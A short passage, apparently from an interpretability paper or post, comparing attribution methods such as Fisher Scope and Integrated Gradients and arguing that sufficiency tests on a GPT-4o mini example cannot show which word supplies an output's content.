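Fisher Scope's large lead over Integrated Gradients disappears on the smaller model, and Integrated Gradients falls from first to last among the three attribution methods on the larger one. The model and the rankings were the same in both runs, so the change must come from the choice of replacement.

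A sufficiency test reverses the procedure by keeping only the top-ranked words. GPT-4o mini answered "Green" to "Say green" but "Echo" to "green", so an explanation that names both words scores higher on this test. But the test doesn't show which of them supplies the content. To test that, a researcher has to replace the top-ranked word and check whether the output changes to match. Hackmann and colleagues came closest to this with their suffixes, because they predicted how the output should change before they measured it.
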